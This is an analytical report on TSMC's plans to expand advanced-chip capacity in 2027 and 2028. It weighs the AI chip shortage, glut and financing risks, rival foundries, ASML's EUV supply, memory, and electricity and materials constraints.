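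JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual yearly addition. The bank's spending forecast of $199 billion for the two years looks low for so much capacity. Even if none of that went to packaging, it would come to about $0.7 billion for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity, whereas Tom's Hardware puts the cost of the same amount of 2-nanometre capacity at $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion. Cheaper 3-nanometre lines and tools that TSMC paid for in 2026 could explain part of the gap.

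Other analysts doubt spending will rise so fast. In late November, 聯合新聞網 cited unnamed analysts who think TSMC's discipline will keep annual spending below $100 billion until after 2030, when it starts using expensive High-NA EUV machines in volume production.

Suppliers may also limit TSMC's spending. Morningstar raised its forecasts of that spending for 2026 to 2030 by an average of 22% after the July call, but said they depended partly on ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. ASML plans to expand its capacity by 30% in 2027 and by another 30% in 2028, or 69% over the two years. JPMorgan forecasts that TSMC's spending will rise by 76% over the same period.

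## Whether the new capacity will match demand

On its October earnings call, TSMC told analysts that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and that it had seen no sign of weakening demand, according to 박지은's *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (2026). That same week, chip shares fell around the world because investors doubted that AI companies could keep raising the money to buy chips. TSMC and the investors could both be right, because most of the capacity TSMC is paying for now will open in 2028 or later, and a shortage in 2027 is weak evidence that customers will need it then.

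### How large the shortage is

On TSMC's July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30% to 50% above what the company could supply, a gap they thought it could close in three or four years. He asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei gave no number but called it "a very big gap". In November 2025 he had informally estimated that capacity was about three times short of customers' plans, which would mean a gap far above 50%.

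How long a shortage lasts also depends on how fast demand and capacity grow:

years to close the gap = ln(demand ÷ supply) ÷ ln((1 + capacity growth) ÷ (1 + demand growth))

The table uses an assumed growth rate of 50% a year for advanced-chip capacity. This is between the rates TSMC announced in May, which were 25% for 3- and 5-nanometre chips and 70% for 2-nanometre chips.

| Demand compared with supply today | Years to close if demand grows 40% a year | Years to close if demand grows 20% a year |
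|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 times | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 times | 15.9 | 4.9 |

If demand growth slowed from 40% to 20%, the shortage would last less than two years instead of six. A glut would then be likely, because fabs that TSMC had already started building would keep opening. At 20% growth, capacity would exceed demand by 25% one year after catching up with it.

JPMorgan expects the gap to keep widening, 聯合新聞網 reports, even though it thinks TSMC will add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028. The bank calls this two to three times the usual yearly addition, which implies that TSMC usually adds about 58,000, or 4% of its present total. That roughly fits what TSMC said in October, when it described its past growth as a mid to high single-digit percentage a year. On JPMorgan's figures, total capacity would grow by about 8% in 2027 and 11% in 2028, starting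 from the 2025 level. The effect on AI chips would be much larger, since TSMC plans to put most of its new capacity into advanced processes.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that the company's biggest customers had also concluded that demand for their chips would outpace supply until at least 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). They based this on a growing number of long-term commitments from their own customers. Such commitments are better evidence than sales forecasts, as long as the buyers can still pay when the chips arrive.

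The shortage also limits AI companies' sales. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 and would have added more with more computing power. The gap that sceptics see between AI spending and AI revenue is therefore partly due to the lack of chips.

### Does TSMC's caution hold AI back?

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in January, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, that TSMC has held back the whole AI industry. He cited the latest results from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, whose executives all described more demand for computing than they could serve. He attributed the shortage to TSMC's spending, which fell slightly in 2023 and 2024 while the cloud companies' spending was rising fast. He expected the shortage to last because TSMC's planned increase for 2026 was still smaller than the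 cloud companies' increases.

Thompson considers this caution rational. Most of a foundry's costs remain when orders disappear, and excess capacity can hold prices down for years. But TSMC's caution shifts risk to cloud companies, which lose sales if it builds too little. They can easily overlook that loss, since a lack of chips doesn't bankrupt them.

A simple calculation shows how a foundry and its customers can agree on a forecast and still want different amounts of capacity. An extra unit of capacity is worth building if

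p > L ÷ (G + L)

where p is the chance that someone will need the unit, G is the gain if they do and L is the loss if they don't. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Who bears the gain and the loss | Gain | Loss | Lowest chance at which building pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company, if it paid for the capacity itself | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| TSMC, if customers without chips go to a rival | 10 | 5 | 33% |
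| TSMC, if customers without chips wait and buy later | 3 | 5 | 63% |

If the chance is 50%, the cloud company wants the extra capacity, but TSMC builds it only if refusing would lose the customer. Thompson concludes that TSMC's customers will achieve little by pleading with it and should help make Samsung or Intel a real alternative. The threat of losing business would push TSMC to invest more, and the rival's factories would add further capacity.

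Thompson's argument fits 2023 to 2025 better than late 2026. When he made it, the midpoint of TSMC's budget was 32% above its 2025 spending, and by July it was 52% above. In April, according to Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026), he wrote that TSMC had moved from scepticism to conviction, and pointed to Wei's unusually specific remarks about agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks for their users). In October Wei said TSMC would not "leave food on the table for others", according to NOWnews's *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026), so the fear of losing customers already seems to influence its plans.

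It is also unclear how much revenue the cloud companies lost. The executives who reported unmet demand were defending their spending to shareholders, and they did not say how profitable the lost sales would have been. If the companies are confident in those profits, they could take on some of TSMC's risk by paying for capacity in advance or guaranteeing orders.

### Samsung and Intel as alternatives

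Some of TSMC's customers have begun to assess Intel and Samsung as alternative suppliers, according to JPMorgan. On the July call, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley pointed out that Samsung was making huge profits from memory and that Intel had the support of the US government. He asked whether they might take more of ASML's future EUV machines and build enough capacity to compete with TSMC's most advanced fabs.

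Wei replied by quoting a customer who said that choosing a chip technology is not like buying milk from 7-Eleven. Wei said it takes about five years for a customer to learn the process, run test chips on it, prepare capacity with the foundry and ramp up production. Thompson, who wants customers to make the move, concedes that it is very risky for them, because the new process may be worse and make them lose time in the market.

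Some customers have a head start in moving work to TSMC's rivals. Tesla already has a deal with Samsung, and Microsoft and others have agreed to use Intel's packaging, which gives them some experience of working with Intel. JPMorgan nevertheless expects TSMC to stay about one process generation ahead of both rivals, partly because it is expanding faster and bringing A14 forward.

A customer who started moving a design to Samsung or Intel in late 2026 would reach high volume around 2031 on Wei's estimate, or perhaps 2029 if the work went unusually well. The two companies can therefore do little to ease the 2027 shortage unless customers began the work earlier. Their extra output would arrive as TSMC's new fabs reach full production, so it could turn a balanced market into an oversupplied one.

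Wei said in October that TSMC's planning includes the capacity of rivals and of customers that make some of their own chips. Rivals' capacity is hard to estimate because it depends on yield. If a low-yield line doubles its yield, its output of good chips also doubles, without any new construction that TSMC could have observed beforehand.

### Could the money run out?

The investors who sold chip shares in October were worried mainly about financing. Yields on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5.2%, and Firmus, a data-centre operator backed by Nvidia, had just shelved a $5 billion share offering in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *‘Brutal session’ for chip stocks shows AI trade is turning*. Mint's *Chip Selloff Triggers 7% Korea Rout After CEO’s ‘Casino’ Warning* reported that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said financing may be a bigger problem than chip shortages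 and compared the mood among investors to a casino. Tan's warning is more credible because Broadcom, which helps large companies design AI chips, would benefit from more spending.

US chip shares fell roughly 16% over eight straight sessions, their longest losing streak since 2008, according to The Straits Times' *AI trade reversal pierces Asia's star picks-and-shovels stocks* (2026). Bonds issued by CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, dropped to prices that signal distress. Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI computing and often borrow heavily to buy it. The consultancy Gartner expects 80% of them to fail or be taken over in the coming years and sees a risk of write-downs on projects worth a total of $3.5 trillion, according to onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026).

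Higher interest rates add less to the cost of chips than to the cost of buildings, because loans for chips are repaid sooner. A company that borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years pays $2.37 billion a year at 6% interest. At 9.75%, the rate SoftBank offered on some of its debt in September, it pays $2.62 billion, or 10% more. The same rise in rates adds 32% to the annual payment on a building loan repaid over 20 years. But chips are useless without a building, so a company that cancels a data centre also cancels the chips for it.

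Being refused a loan does more damage than paying a higher interest rate, and TSMC's largest final customers are much less vulnerable to it than the neoclouds. Wei checked these large customers' finances in January and found that the companies were very rich. If a neocloud fails, a richer company may buy its data centres and keep using them, but it would probably order fewer new chips while using them.

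Share prices are an indirect measure of whether capacity will match demand. Despite recent falls, the main US chip index was up 68% for the year on 13 October. On one of the worst days of that week, SK Hynix lost more than 10% and TSMC only 1.8%, according to reporter.gr, citing *CNBC*. Investors evidently saw less risk in TSMC than in memory makers.

AI companies' revenue is better evidence. *OpenAI sorgt für Unruhe bei Aktien von Intel, Marvell, Micron, Arm* reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was just under $50 billion at the end of September, about $20 billion less than earlier press estimates. OpenAI expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would require growth of more than 40% in three months. Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, but Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners, which OpenAI leaves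 out.

The two companies' figures total about $115 billion a year. TSMC's high-performance computing business alone brought in $31.8 billion in the third quarter, or $127 billion at an annual rate. That excludes Nvidia's profit and the cost of memory, buildings and electricity. The comparison is rough, because this part of TSMC's business includes PC processors, and companies such as Google and Meta also use AI chips to improve products they already sell. Still, AI revenue has to grow a great deal to justify the chips TSMC is already making, and more to justify those from its new fabs.

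### What if AI development slows down?

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development of the most capable AI models. *AI放緩誰先遭殃* (張) reported that the main chip index fell 5.86% in a day. Nvidia's shares fell more than 3%, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) attributed the split to investors separating companies that depend on AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

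*Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) cites industry sources who said demand for AI infrastructure would probably keep rising. Analysts at Bloomberg likewise expected little effect on AI chip revenue in 2026 and 2027, according to 張, because safety testing, extra training and constant monitoring all need computing power. That may well be true, but TSMC will sell everything it can make in 2027 on almost any forecast, and whether the new fabs are needed depends on demand after that.

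Kevin Zhang splits the chip industry's growth in 2026 evenly between training AI models and running them, and he expects running them to contribute much more than training by 2030. If growth from training stopped, roughly half of the 2026 growth would remain. But growth from running models could slow too, because people use AI more when new models can do more.

A shift from training AI models to running them could also leave some data centres too far from users. 張 cites a Bernstein estimate that 74% of the electricity CoreWeave has reserved is in rural areas. Rural sites are acceptable for training, but services such as live voice conversation need computers closer to their users. CoreWeave's contracts require customers to pay for capacity even if they don't use it, so the problem would appear only when those contracts end.

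### Few buyers, and what a glut would cost

Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research told Wei in July that TSMC depended more on its five largest customers than at any time in its history. Wei wasn't concerned, and said many new companies were entering AI. Having more customers reduces the harm to TSMC if one of them makes a bad chip or loses a market. It protects TSMC less from a general fall in AI spending, because Nvidia, AMD and the designers of custom chips sell largely to the same few cloud companies.

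Other products could not fill the gap. A capacity of 117,000 wafers a month would make about 75 million phone chips a month, or 900 million a year, enough for most of the smartphones sold worldwide, and phone makers already buy the chips they need. In October Wei also said TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027 because rising component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer products. 张's transcript shows that he was talking about consumer and price-sensitive markets and that he called demand for advanced processes extremely strong, although onvista contrasted his caution with ASML's optimism.

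The 2023 slump cut TSMC's gross margin by about eight percentage points in two quarters, which gives some idea of what a glut would cost. One can roughly estimate the cost of a future glut by assuming that two-thirds of TSMC's present production costs are fixed and that these fixed costs grow by 20% a year, the rate at which Bank of America expects depreciation to rise.

| After two years | Gross margin |
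|---|---|
| Today's margin, for comparison | 66% |
| Revenue has not grown | 56% |
| Revenue has fallen by 20% | 48% |

TSMC would still be profitable at a margin of 48%, and it has large cash reserves. A glut would cost its shareholders years of high profits, while weaker companies that had borrowed to buy chips or build data centres could fail.

### How TSMC checks demand

TSMC does not build all the capacity its customers ask for. In July, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked Wei how the company plans its capacity. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives have to be aggressive and each gives him the number that fits their own ambitions.

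If three companies each plan honestly for half of the same market, their orders add up to 150% of it, and TSMC has to guess which of them will fall short. A long shortage makes the problem worse, because a customer who expects to receive only half of its order has a reason to ask for twice as much and later cancel what it doesn't need. TSMC therefore compares customers' requests with its own estimate of the whole market. Wei admitted that the resulting judgment "might not be correct".

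The company also checks whether its chips will be used. In July Wei said it was following the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and server racks, to make sure chips did not end up in storage. By October it had sent a team to the United States to look at construction and power supply. 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports that the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC said demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for electricity, construction and customers' finances.

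However, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, said that only about 5 of 16 gigawatts of announced data-centre capacity were under construction, and that buyers of power transformers might wait until 2029, as TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reported in April. Both accounts may be accurate, because at least one big cloud company planned its power supply years ahead, when many newer data-centre companies did not exist.

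Electricity could soon become the tighter limit. After losses, 10,000 wafers yield about 228,000 of the imaginary two-chip accelerators described earlier. Suppose each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of memory, networking and cooling. If a quarter of the capacity JPMorgan expects TSMC to add in 2027 went to such accelerators, a year's output would need 16 gigawatts, as much as all the projects in Hoffman's figure. Some accelerators would replace older ones and use their power supply, but most of the growth in computing needs new electricity.

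Site visits are good evidence about the next year or two. An inspector can see whether a building has a roof, a grid connection and space for racks, and so whether chips shipped in 2027 will run. But a fab started in 2026 will reach full output between 2029 and 2031, and the data centres TSMC visits in 2026 will probably be full before then. Inspections can't show whether AI users will pay enough by that time to finance another round of data centres. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but told Hariharan he was "not very sure" whether it would dip before then.

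TSMC's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Its 2021 building programme ended in the slump of 2023, and its 2023 forecast for AI revenue was far too low. Being able to change its plans protects it better than forecasting does. It can build the shell of a fab early and decide later how quickly to equip it and for which process, as it did in Japan, and it can slow the later Arizona plants. It loses this flexibility once the tools arrive and depreciation begins.

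### Lithography machines and memory

Even if demand holds, TSMC may not be able to build as fast as it wants. In July Huang said the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October he called equipment supply tight. Early planning with suppliers may keep TSMC's current projects on time, but the company is less able to speed them up.

ASML plans to expand capacity by 30% in both 2027 and 2028, but it still expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed what it can make in those years. Tom's Hardware reports that some customers already want to order for 2030. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for about $4.6 billion, or about $270 million each. At that pace it would sell 68 a year, and 30% annual growth would raise that to about 88 in 2027 and 115 in 2028.

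By a rough calculation, TSMC would need about 25 EUV machines in 2027 and 38 in 2028 for the additions JPMorgan forecasts, or 29% and 33% of ASML's output. This assumes that each machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, for about 115,000 exposures a month, and that each wafer needs 25 EUV exposures. Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, so the additions look possible if TSMC keeps its usual share. If the machines exposed only 100 wafers an hour, as they might with a stronger dose of light, TSMC would need well over half of ASML's output.

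Other buyers want those machines too. ASML expects its sales of equipment for memory production to rise by about 75% in 2026, and memory makers already accounted for 46% of equipment revenue in the third quarter. South Korea, home to Samsung and SK Hynix, bought almost as much as Taiwan. ASML also earned about $450 million more than it had forecast from servicing and upgrading machines, largely because customers bought upgrades that raise output. Such upgrades let TSMC make more exposures without adding machines or buildings.

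The memory makers' purchases also help TSMC, because an accelerator cannot ship without HBM. In March, Chiam and colleagues listed memory alongside 3-nanometre wafers among the constraints on AI. Larger packages need more HBM. TSMC's current packages hold up to 12 stacks, and those planned for 2028 would hold 20. If every customer moved from 12 stacks to 20, HBM output would have to rise by two-thirds to supply the same number of packages.

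By October some investors feared a worldwide glut of memory from 2029, partly because the Chinese manufacturer CXMT was making progress. A glut would mean that memory supply no longer limited TSMC's customers at about the time its new fabs reach full output. However, these investors were worried about memory in general, and a surplus of ordinary memory does not guarantee enough HBM, which is harder to make.

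### Electricity, materials and labour

In January, Wei worried first about electricity for TSMC's own fabs in Taiwan. The vice economics minister, Ho Chin-tsang, replied that the government had included AI and new chip factories in its forecasts and that there would be enough power until 2032, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI需求強勁 魏哲家擔心台灣電力*. Taiwan's semiconductor association was less confident and asked for a more stable supply, more low-carbon energy and changes to rules it considers unreasonable limits on green power.

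The minister's assurance covers the years in which TSMC's current projects will open, but fabs run for decades. It also concerns generating capacity rather than the supply of fuel. Taiwan has phased out nuclear power and imports nearly all of its fuel. Much of its electricity comes from natural gas, which arrives by ship in liquid form, and its tanks hold only weeks of supply. A long interruption in shipments would force the government to choose who gets electricity, and a power cut can ruin the wafers in a fab's machines.

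A conflict in the Middle East could affect fuel and materials at the same time. TechSoda reported that TSMC warned in April of higher prices for specialised chemicals and gases because of fighting there. Qatar exports liquefied natural gas as well as helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and find leaks in vacuum equipment. TSMC can easily absorb a higher helium price because the gas is a small part of the cost of a wafer. It would have a serious problem only if helium supplies stopped for longer than its stocks and recycling could cover.

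Rare earths are a less direct risk. China refines most of the world's supply, and chip factories use these metals in polishing materials and in the magnets inside their machines. If China cut exports, the first effect on TSMC would probably be late deliveries from equipment makers, which are already struggling to keep up.

TSMC has about twice as many phases under construction as in the past, so it also needs roughly twice as many crews to build clean rooms and install tools, unless the projects have become simpler. The 13 plants in Taiwan all draw on the same workforce. As of October, the new 3-nanometre fabs were still on schedule, but most of the tools for 2027 and 2028 had not yet arrived.
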